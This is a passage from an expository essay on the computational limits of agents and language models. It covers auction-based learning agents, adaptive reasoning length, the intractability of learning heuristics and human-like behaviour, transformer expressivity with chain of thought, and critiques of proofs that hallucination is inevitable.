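One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly *x*ₜ. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, and its estimate must eventually be at least *x*ₜ in every round. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average when the agent tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record keeps improving, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Because the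 agent must not overestimate, it must earn about as much as the larger of *x*ₜ and ½. This requires taking the digit when *x*ₜ is below ½ and the sure payment when *x*ₜ is above ½, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both conditions by holding an auction among its hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore lose money, and they eventually stop winning because no hypothesis can bid more than it has. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can eventually try again. The program needs slightly more time than its hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no such agent can be as fast as all the programs it judges.

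They also prove that if a hypothesis can quickly identify an option that guarantees a given reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. The same applies to options whose rewards a program with the agent's computing power can't distinguish from random.

All these guarantees concern averages over infinitely many rounds, so an agent that wastes its first billion decisions can still satisfy both conditions. Learning can also be very slow. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the *i*th hypothesis receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Suppose the first hypothesis wins every auction by promising 0.4 and delivering it, while the tenth would reliably earn 0.5. The tenth can't outbid the first until its allowances add up to more than 0.4, which takes about 10¹⁷ rounds. Another scheme could shorten this wait, but no theorem in the paper limits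 how long an agent may take to learn.

### Language models that learn when to stop

Language models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token, or word fragment, takes computing time. Training can teach them to save some of that time. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that penalizes a model for computation much as Halpern and colleagues penalize their agent. The reward for a chain of reasoning is the increase in the logarithm of the right answer's probability, minus a fixed penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.001, a chain that raises the probability from 20% to 80% earns a positive reward if it is no longer than 1,386 tokens, while one that raises it from 95% to 99% can be no longer than 41.

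Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. It correctly answered 78.2% of 500 mathematics problems held back from training, close to the original model's score. On the easier word problems in GSM8K, it used 76% fewer tokens. Its short answers were right more often than its long ones, which indicates that the model learned to reserve long reasoning for harder problems.

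The value of further reasoning seems to depend on the question. In tests on Qwen3 models, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length affected accuracy mainly on questions that a model got right in 25% to 75% of its attempts. On those questions, much shorter or much longer reasoning made the answers worse. Rewarding length directly could backfire and produce longer, more repetitive text.

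These models decide how long to work on a single question. Sharing a fixed number of tokens among several questions is closer to the newspaper company's problem. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a knapsack problem in which the number of tokens each question needs is uncertain. Models seem to do this less well without special training. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models take little account of how many points each question is worth when they divide up their tokens.

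## Does training move the difficulty from deciding to learning?

Language models can learn when to stop reasoning, and the mail sorter ran a sequence of networks that its designers had worked out beforehand. Both decide quickly because a slower process, training or design, has already found a good rule. Finding that rule is also a computational problem, and it can be harder than any decision the agent later makes with it.

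### Ordering the cues for Take The Best

Take The Best is one of the simple heuristics in Gigerenzer's toolbox. It compares two options by checking cues in a fixed order and chooses based on the first cue that tells them apart. *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) illustrates it with the question of whether Hamburg or Düsseldorf has more inhabitants. The heuristic correctly picks Hamburg if the first cue is having a football team in the national league, but it picks Düsseldorf if the first cue is having a single letter on car licence plates, because Düsseldorf's plates show D and Hamburg's show HH.

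Using the heuristic takes at most one step per cue, but choosing the order of the cues is harder. The nine cues in the original study of German cities have 362,880 possible orders, and 30 cues have about 2.7 × 10³². Schmitt and Martignon proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order makes at most a given number of mistakes on a list of pairs. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an order that makes at most a fixed multiple of the fewest possible mistakes.

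Take The Best ranks cues by *validity*, the share of pairs a cue gets right among those it tells apart. Ranking cues this way can go wrong.

| Pair | Cue A | Cue B | Cue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | no difference |
| 4 | no difference | right | wrong |

The validities are 1 for A, ¼ for B and ⅔ for C, so Take The Best checks A, then C, then B, and gets pair 4 wrong. A greedy method does better by recalculating the validities after each choice, using only the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. A settles the first three pairs, so only pair 4 remains. B predicts it correctly, so B comes next and the heuristic makes no mistakes.

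Schmitt and Martignon prove that the greedy method always finds a faultless order if one exists. The hard cases are therefore those in which every order makes some mistakes. In these cases, the greedy method may make more mistakes than the best order by a factor that grows with the number of cues. If a method may also reverse the meaning of cues, it can easily guarantee at least half as many right answers as the best strategy. But if the best strategy gets 990 of 1,000 pairs right, this guarantees only 495, which is fewer than the 500 or so expected from flipping a coin.

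Schmitt and Martignon show that a learner doesn't need much data to choose an order, since the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of cues. The examples contain enough information, unlike the trials of the agent that had to guess which action led to a trap. But the learner lacks a fast way to find the best order. Schmitt and Martignon conclude that no polynomial-time learner can reliably come close to the best order for every distribution of pairs, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

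### Adapting a whole toolbox

Gigerenzer's theory credits evolution and learning with filling the toolbox. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, asked how hard that job is. The input to their adaptation problem consists of:

- the situations an agent may face, and the string of bits by which it perceives each one;
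- the available actions, with a score between 0 and 1 for taking them in each situation;
- a class of possible *architectures*, which are ways of choosing actions, each with a cost;
- a minimum average score and a maximum cost.

The task is to find an architecture that belongs to the class and meets both limits. Rich and colleagues consider four classes, each taken from a theory of how the mind works.

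| Class | What the architecture does | Finding a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive toolbox | Chooses with fast heuristics that together look at only a few bits | Intractable |
| Massive modularity | Runs many specialised modules that each look at only a few bits | Intractable |
| Resource rationality | Uses a heuristic that balances the quality of decisions against the cost of computing them | Intractable |
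| Classical rationality | Searches all the actions for the one with the highest expected utility | Tractable |

The three intractability proofs translate an NP-hard problem called Exact Cover by 3-Sets into the adaptation problem. The task in Exact Cover by 3-Sets is to decide, from a set of items and a list of triples of those items, whether some of the triples together contain each item exactly once.

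A simplified version of the translation shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an animal faces 30 dangers, and each possible warning sign occurs with exactly three of them. The animal should flee from every danger but stay put in one safe situation, which has no warning signs. Its rule may check only ten signs. If none of the ten occurs with some danger, that danger looks the same as the safe situation, and the animal will get one of them wrong. A faultless rule therefore needs ten signs that together cover all 30 dangers, and since each sign covers three, no danger can be covered twice. The finished rule is easy to use, because the animal flees if it notices any of the ten signs, but choosing those signs is as hard as finding an exact cover.

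An animal that always flees is right in 30 of the 31 situations, or about 97%, so a slightly lower standard makes this example easy. But a low required average doesn't make adaptation easy in general. If we add 31 situations in which every action scores 0, an average of 0.5 again requires a perfect rule for the original 31. Always fleeing still earns about 97% of the best achievable score, and NP-hardness alone doesn't determine how hard it is to find a rule that comes this close.

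The classical maximiser is easy to supply because one short program works in every environment. It lists the actions, calculates the expected utility of each and takes the best. The agent must repeat this intractable calculation for every decision, but the adaptation problem doesn't count it, since resource use varies only for the resource-rational architectures. The table therefore compares the work of finding each architecture and leaves out the work of running it. Rich and colleagues similarly conclude that the three other theories make deciding easy only by shifting the difficulty to evolution.

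Rich and colleagues argue that evolution is bound by the limits of tractable computation even though it doesn't try to solve anything, because it is a randomised process of mutation and selection, and randomised processes can't exceed those limits. This is a good argument against a guarantee that evolution will find a fast, good architecture whatever the environment. It is weaker for a particular species, which needed a good rule for only one environment. Rich and colleagues themselves suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that agents tend to face tasks they can solve.

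An earlier master's thesis, *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (Sweers, 2015), supports this view. Sweers found that adapting a toolbox takes only polynomial time under certain restrictions on the environment. She also points out that Schmitt and Martignon assumed very little about the environment when they proved their results on cue orders. But she cites simulations by Otworowska and colleagues suggesting that evolution alone could not produce good toolboxes, even in a simple environment with one correct action per situation.

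### Learning to behave like a person

Several of the same researchers have since applied this kind of argument to machine learning. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. From these examples she has to produce a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

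Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*|/|B| + ε(*n*).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B*ₛ* contains those that people might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the probability that a random behaviour is human-like, so the program only has to beat chance by ε(*n*). This margin can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, one of which is human-like, and the margin is 1/*n*². For situations of 100 bits, the program has to be right 50.01% of the time. The engineer can also fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

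The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. We receive examples that each consist of *n* bits and a label of 0 or 1, along with a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some fast program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of at most *k* bits predicts the labels better than chance, except by a negligible margin.

The problem is to tell which case holds. If the engineer had a fast learning method, we could give it these examples as if they were human behaviour, set K equal to *k*, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. A program that beats chance would show that the first case holds, because no such program exists in the second. Telling 50.01% from 50% reliably takes about a billion fresh examples, which is still polynomial in *n*. If the method sometimes fails, we can run it many times and keep the best program.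 A fast learning method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so no such method exists if fast randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that every AI system engineers build must fall short of even this low standard and be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They think a system that seems human-like hasn't yet been tested rigorously enough. They add that building the mind piece by piece can't help, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole.

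However, a program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly all the time. A program that errs on 1% of all 100-bit strings makes about 10²⁸ errors. The stronger claim, that real systems can't beat chance at predicting human behaviour, depends on whether the theorem is about human behaviour at all.

### Any distribution, or the human one?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption. The engineer needs a method that learns from examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies her method to Hirahara's examples instead. It therefore assumes that the method works on any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that worked only on human behaviour might learn nothing from Hirahara's examples, and so might not help solve his problem.

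Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that nobody can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, because the proof uses no facts about people. Yet neural networks have learned to classify these images. The proof would apply equally to learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is easy. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that every fast learning method fails on *some* distribution. It doesn't follow that human behaviour is unlearnable, just as it doesn't follow from the NP-completeness of SAT that a particular formula is hard, since the formula might have only two variables in each clause, which would make it easy to solve.

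The low standard makes the theorem stronger but its application to people less plausible. For example, a random guess at the next character someone types in English, out of 26 letters and the space, is right about 4% of the time. A program that always predicts a space is right about 17% of the time. So a one-line program can easily beat chance at predicting this small part of human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because their engineer has perfect data and a low standard to meet. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions make the engineer's task easier, but that requiring a method that works for arbitrary distributions may make it harder. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves, which alone rules out a vast number of distributions. A learning method can also have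 an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, that suits this structure. Convolutional networks learned to classify photographs partly because they are built to detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image.

One might repair the argument by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For instance, people can encrypt a message with pen and paper, and if they use a secret random key only once, nobody can learn to predict the result from other messages. Guerzhoy doubts that such cases are interesting when the data leave out the key. If the data include people's intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. He also questions whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than mostly well-known ones whose code could be in the training data.

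Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. His objection seems decisive against the 2024 proof, because the theorem is about a learner that must work for every distribution and the conclusion concerns only one. In a later article from Radboud University, researchers including van Rooij and Guest make a different case against treating AI models as theories of the mind. People used tide tables to predict ebb and flood long before they understood the tides, and nobody thinks the tables explain them. This argument applies even to models that predict very accurately, as tide tables can, so it doesn't rely on the theorem. It also doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection.

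### Why a large network can be easier to train than a small one

A much older result about training seems to conflict even more directly with practice, since engineers routinely train neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network with only three units is NP-complete. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, or 0 otherwise. Two units read the input and the third combines their outputs. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds makes the network give the right answer on every example in a list.

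The three-unit problem is hard partly because the network is small. If we can add units, fitting the examples becomes easy. Suppose the network should output 1 for the input 1011. We add a unit with weights +1, −1, +1 and +1 and a threshold of 3. Its sum is 3 for 1011 and at most 2 for every other four-bit input, so it responds only to 1011. We do the same for every example labelled 1, and a final unit outputs 1 if any of these units responds. A million examples need at most a million such units, and we can set all the weights in one pass through the data. Blum and Rivest also gave a case in which switching to a more powerful network makes training easier.

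The network built this way is useless for new inputs, because it has memorised the examples and outputs 0 for everything else. Engineers instead start with random weights in a large network and change them in many small steps that reduce the errors on the examples. On many real tasks, the resulting network also works on inputs it has never seen. Blum and Rivest's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about finding a perfect fit with a tiny fixed network for any list of examples, including lists designed to be difficult. Engineers can choose the size of the network, accept some errors and give up on a task if training goes badly.

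The 2024 proof also uses a size limit. The second of Hirahara's two cases rules out good predictions only by programs of at most *k* bits. If the learner could output a much longer program, we could no longer tell from its success which case holds. The argument therefore doesn't cover networks that are allowed to be far larger than necessary, whatever distribution their data come from.

But larger networks don't make every learning problem easy. If secure ciphers exist, some functions are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to any fast learner that sees only inputs and outputs. No polynomial-time training method can learn to predict such a function, whatever the size of the network. Data from a cipher are an extreme case, but results that hold for every distribution must cover such cases. *A Theory of Universal Learning* describes a related criticism of the standard theory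 of how many examples a learner needs. Real data are rarely the worst case, and in experiments the paper cites, learners improved with more examples much faster than the standard theory predicts.

### Training as advice

Even if training is slow, an agent that uses the result many times may save work overall. If training takes as much computation as a billion decisions and the agent then makes a trillion, training adds only 0.1% to the computation per decision. Complexity theorists have a model that doesn't count the computation used for preparation. In this model, a program receives an *advice string* along with its input. The advice can differ between input lengths but must be the same for all inputs of one length, and its length may grow only polynomially with the input length. The class P/poly contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with such advice. The weights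 of a trained network act as advice, since the network uses the same weights for every input.

The model allows any amount of work to find the advice, and the advice may even be uncomputable. For example, the input could be a row of *n* 1s, and the question whether the *n*th program in some list halts. There is only one input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough to answer. No algorithm, including training, can compute all these bits, but the agent in this model receives them anyway. A limit that applies even to agents given the best possible advice therefore applies however they are trained.

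Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved such a result in 1980. It concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, which resembles the arithmetical hierarchy except that every "there is" and "for every" ranges over strings of polynomial length and the final condition is quick to check. SAT is on the first level because it is the problem of deciding whether there is an assignment that makes a formula true. One problem on the second level is deciding whether there is a smaller circuit that, for every input, gives the same output as a given circuit. Most researchers believe that each further alternation of "there is" and "for every" allows harder problems, though nobody has proved it. By the Karp–Lipton theorem, if SAT is in P/poly, the hierarchy *collapses* to its second level, meaning that every problem on a higher level can be restated with just two alternating phrases.

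The proof turns a "for every ... there is" question into a "there is ... for every" question. Suppose we want to know whether for every string *x* there is a string *y* that passes some quick test. For a given *x*, deciding whether such a *y* exists is a SAT problem. If small circuits solve SAT, one of them can also be used to find *y* bit by bit. We set the first bit to 1, use the circuit to check whether the rest can still be completed, change the bit to 0 if it can't, and go on to the next bit. The original statement is then true exactly when there is a small circuit that, for every *x*, leads to a *y* that passes the test. A faulty circuit can't make a false statement pass, because we test each *y* it produces. Repeating this step reduces any longer chain of alternating "for every" and "there is" to just two.

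A neural network with polynomially many units, and weights of polynomially many digits, is equivalent to a circuit of polynomial size. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no series of such networks, one for each input size, solves SAT exactly at every size. This obstacle differs from the one in Rich and colleagues' adaptation problem, where a good rule for the animal with ten warning signs may exist but be hard to find. For SAT, on the same assumption, any polynomial limit on network size leaves some input sizes for which no network within the limit is always right, so longer training, better data or a better training method can't produce one.

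Karp and Lipton's theorem allows a network to be wrong about some formulas, though the 2012 argument by Hemaspaandra and Williams limits how rare a fast program's mistakes can be if P differs from NP. The theorem also gives no figure for any particular input size. A table can store the right answer for every 20-bit formula in about a million entries, but a table for 100-bit formulas would be far too large to build. There may still be a network that is always right about 100-bit formulas and small enough to build. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only how fast the networks must grow as the formulas get longer.

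## What bounds apply to a language model that acts as an agent?

Karp and Lipton's theorem applies to a network modeled as a circuit, which computes its answer to a question in a single run. A language-model agent runs its network thousands of times, with its earlier output as part of the input, and may store notes or call other programs. What it can compute depends on how many times the network runs and how much the agent can store.

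### One pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and sends all the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one token, which completes a *forward pass*. A longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers.

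Complexity theorists describe such shallow, parallel computation with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with polynomially many gates and a fixed depth, which is the length of the longest path through the circuit. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and it may have any number of inputs, as may AND and OR gates. TC⁰ circuits can average *n* numbers, for example.

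In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that if the number of bits in each stored number grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, a forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Twenty bits are enough to number the positions in a text of a million tokens. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a shallow circuit, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. They also showed that one program with very little memory can produce the circuit for every input length. Without this condition, TC⁰ would include undecidable problems, because the circuit for each length could have an uncomputable bit built into it.

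*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the limit to precision far beyond what is practical. Real models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32, which makes them even weaker on very long inputs. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a forward pass with fixed precision can only solve problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits can't even determine, for inputs of every length, whether most of the bits are 1.

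Keeping track of five cups as they are rearranged is probably outside TC⁰. The input is a list of *n* rearrangements, and the task is to find the cups' final order. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same task as composing permutations of five elements. With two cups, it would be enough to check whether the number of swaps is odd. With five, the order of the rearrangements matters, and nobody has found a fixed-depth method or proved that none exists. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that whether TC⁰ equals P is still an open question.

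Even if the conjecture is true, it may not matter for inputs of realistic length. A circuit can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, which reduces 1,024 of them to one in ten rounds. If each transformer layer could do one round, 30 layers would be enough for a billion rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits are asymptotic and that a transformer may easily solve these problems when the input is short.

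STRIPS planning is provably outside this version of TC⁰, because every problem in the class can be solved with a logarithmic amount of memory, and PSPACE-complete problems such as STRIPS planning need more. So no transformer can decide in one pass, for planning tasks of every size, whether a plan exists.

### Reasoning over many tokens

A model that writes out a *chain of thought* produces each token using the tokens it has already written. In the cup problem, it can write down the order of the cups after every rearrangement, so each new line depends only on the previous line and the next rearrangement.

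*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol the machine is now scanning. It adds up the moves to find the current square, finds the last step when the machine was on that square, and reads what the machine wrote there.

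Suppose the machine starts on square 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now on square 1, where it last wrote a symbol in step 2, so the transformer looks up the token for step 2. If the machine had never visited the square, the transformer would use the original input.

A polynomial number of tokens is therefore enough for any problem in P. It is not enough for problems outside P, because polynomially many passes that each take polynomial time still take polynomial time in total. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the known results for different numbers of reasoning tokens. These results assume logarithmic precision, except in some of the constructions for unlimited reasoning.

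| Reasoning tokens for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every problem a finite automaton can solve, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² steps |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Every problem a Turing machine can solve |

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a simplified form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, later proved that transformers with the usual softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine, provided they can represent how far apart two tokens are. These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

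Li and colleagues show that if the network may differ for each input length, polynomially many reasoning tokens are enough to solve every problem in P/poly. These networks can't solve problems outside P/poly with that many tokens, because a circuit of polynomial size can simulate the whole process. So by Karp and Lipton's theorem, they can't solve SAT exactly at every input length, even with this reasoning, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

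### Adding a memory and a loop

Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B could run any algorithm when connected to an unlimited external memory. A short program repeatedly fetched a prompt from the memory, gave it to the model, and stored the values that the model's output assigned.

The prompts made the model carry out the rules of a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. For example, if the machine is in state A and scans a 0, the model has to output instructions to write 0, move right and enter state B. The 15 states and two symbols give 30 cases, which need only 29 prompts because two cases share one. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts, and every output was correct. He had set the model to always choose its most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same output,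 and the simulation should remain correct however long it runs.

Most of this power comes from the memory and the loop. A table with 30 rows could replace the language model, just as a simple table of rules is enough to control any universal Turing machine. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour in this role "brittle" and reports that he could not get it to handle "if-then-else" instructions reliably.

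An ordinary agent receives a new prompt at almost every step, so nobody can check all the prompts in advance. If each step has an independent 99.99% chance of being correct, the agent completes 10,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Universality theorems assume that every step is correct.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the separate memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their system reads a short window at the front of a long string, adds the model's output to the end, and moves the window forward by one symbol, so the string works as a queue that brings old information back to the model. They checked that one prompt made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply all 2,027 rules of a universal system of this kind. But the string must be able to grow without limit, so something outside the model still has to store it.

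### A fixed window and a budget

The *context window* is the longest text a model can read at once. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves how its length limits transformers that have a fixed number of bits and no other storage. If the window has length *s*(*n*) for inputs of length *n*, and *s*(*n*) is at least *n*, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*(*n*). The simple half of the proof is that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by keeping only the latest *s*(*n*) tokens. With a window of polynomial length and unlimited time, a transformer could therefore solve STRIPS planning, although it might have to write exponentially many tokens.

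Any particular model has a context window of fixed length. A window of a million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10^5,000,000 possible contents. As Schuurmans points out, a model that has no other memory and makes no random choices is therefore a finite automaton. Like the program with 100 bits of memory, it must eventually stop or repeat itself, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. *Position* (2026) accordingly argues that the Turing-completeness of transformers "relies heavily on context management", meaning how the surrounding system stores and supplies text.

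A budget limits an agent much more tightly. Suppose an agent may write 100,000 tokens and each takes 10¹² operations. It can perform 10¹⁷ operations, so it can't go through all 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows of the truth table for a formula with 100 variables, even if P equals NP. It may still solve the formula by a better method. Anyone can find out what the agent will output by running it to the end of its budget.

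*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies transformers that simulate a given Turing machine on every input for which the machine stays within set time and memory limits. This framing suits language model agents. The paper also covers transformers that summarise their reasoning as they go, as many agents do when their history no longer fits in the context window.

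### Does the cost of one pass limit an agent?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language-model agents can't carry out or verify tasks above a certain complexity. They estimate that a forward pass on a prompt of N tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, takes about N² × *d* operations, regardless of the prompt's content. For example, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. Sikka and Sikka infer that a model can't correctly carry out a task that takes more operations than its forward pass. They state as a theorem that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, with *n* smaller than N, a model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate".

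The argument applies the amount of computation used for one token to the whole answer. One of its examples is to list every string of length *k* that can be made from two tokens. For *k* = 10, the list contains 1,024 strings and 10,240 tokens, so the model performs at least 10,240 passes while writing it. For *k* = 100, the list is too long for any computer to print, whether or not it runs an agent.

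The theorem doesn't follow even for a single pass. If *n* is smaller than N and no larger than *d*, then *n*³ is less than N² × *d*, so the pass performs more operations than the task needs. In Sikka and Sikka's matrix multiplication example, two *n* × *n* matrices written out in a prompt take up at least 2*n*² tokens, so a pass performs at least 4*n*⁴ × *d* operations, while the standard method needs about *n*³. Having enough operations doesn't guarantee success, though. Tracking five cups takes only about *n* simple steps, but a single pass probably can't do it for every *n*, because its depth is fixed.

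Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models overcome the limit. One is that each reasoning step still takes the same basic amount of computation. But a processor also solves hard problems by executing many simple instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can do the same, since polynomially many tokens are enough for every problem in P, including those that take *n*³ steps.

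Their other reason is that models may write far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks require. This is a real limit, but it depends on the token budget, not on the amount of computation in one forward pass. They mention the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, which is too many for most models to write out. But an agent that can run code can write a program of a few lines that prints them. The computer running the program then generates the moves, so the number of operations in a forward pass no longer matters. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems may overcome some of the limits, but their theorem explicitly includes agents.

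They argue that agents can't check each other's work either, because verification is often harder than the task. They say that an agent that uses no shortcuts has to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to verify that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest. But a standard table method finds the shortest length in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. For hundreds of cities, proving that no shorter tour exists may be infeasible for any program, including an agent. However, an agent that only needs a tour of at most 500 kilometres can verify one by adding up the distances. Verification is therefore often much easier for a satisficer than for an optimiser.

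Sikka and Sikka also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model didn't properly carry out the task. Under this definition, a correct answer would be a hallucination if a heuristic found it with less work than the full computation.

### Must every model be wrong about something?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that no architecture or training method can eliminate false answers. It represents the truth as a function *f* that gives the one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

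Their proof lists all the models in some class, at all stages of training, and all possible inputs. It then constructs an *f* that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the construction might look like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
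| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| "Truth" *f* | no | no | yes |

Every model is wrong at least once. The function *f* is computable because a program can run the models and change their answers. Xu and colleagues make each model wrong infinitely often by choosing an output for the *i*th input that differs from the outputs of the first *i* models.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) states the same two results, but its proof of infinitely many errors has a mistake. On each input *k*, the proof contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. This remainder is always *k*, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. Going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix the proof, because every model would then come up infinitely often.

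Nothing in the proof depends on language models. A calculator that adds perfectly also "hallucinates" on every input with respect to the function that returns the sum plus one. The theorem shows that every program fails to compute some computable function, but not that a model must be wrong about the facts its users care about, since nobody chose those facts to contradict the model's answers. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real world, hallucination is inevitable in the real world too, but this doesn't follow.

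A theorem shows that no training method can learn every computable function from examples. The argument resembles the proof that no program can compute Solomonoff's predictions.

In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) claim that retrieval offers an "absolute escape". They model a system that looks up documents as a machine with an oracle that always returns the right answer. A machine that repeats this answer is never wrong, but only because they assume a perfect source. A real search engine is a program, so combining it with a model produces a larger program, and the same proof applies. Retrieval can still make a model much more accurate about particular facts.

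### Does "I don't know" count as an error?

Mohsin and colleagues also prove that any model that answers 1 or 0 when asked whether a given program halts must be wrong about infinitely many programs. In this theorem, the correct answers are not constructed to contradict the model. If the model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of corrections, like the one in van Rooij and colleagues' lemma about heuristics, would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

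This proof is sound, and it too applies to every computer program, but it allows only two answers, "halts" and "runs forever". Suppose a program may also answer "don't know". It can then avoid ever being wrong by running the program in question for a million steps and answering "halts" if that program stops, "runs forever" if it returns to an earlier configuration, and "don't know" otherwise. The table argument now shows only that "don't know" must be the answer in infinitely many cases, since we could fill in a finite number of missing answers.

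Whether the theorem makes hallucination inevitable therefore depends on how we classify these answers. Mohsin and colleagues call refusal "incompleteness" and distinguish it from hallucination. Shi and colleagues treat both guessing and refusing as leading to hallucination. Xu and colleagues are inconsistent. By their definition, "I don't know" is a wrong output whenever *f* gives a different one, yet they later write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. This is true only because they can choose a new *f* after seeing the answer, whereas whether a program halts doesn't depend on the model's answer.

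A program can make infinitely many errors that are still extremely rare, for example if it is wrong about exactly one string of each length. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. How often the errors occur in practice depends on which questions people ask.

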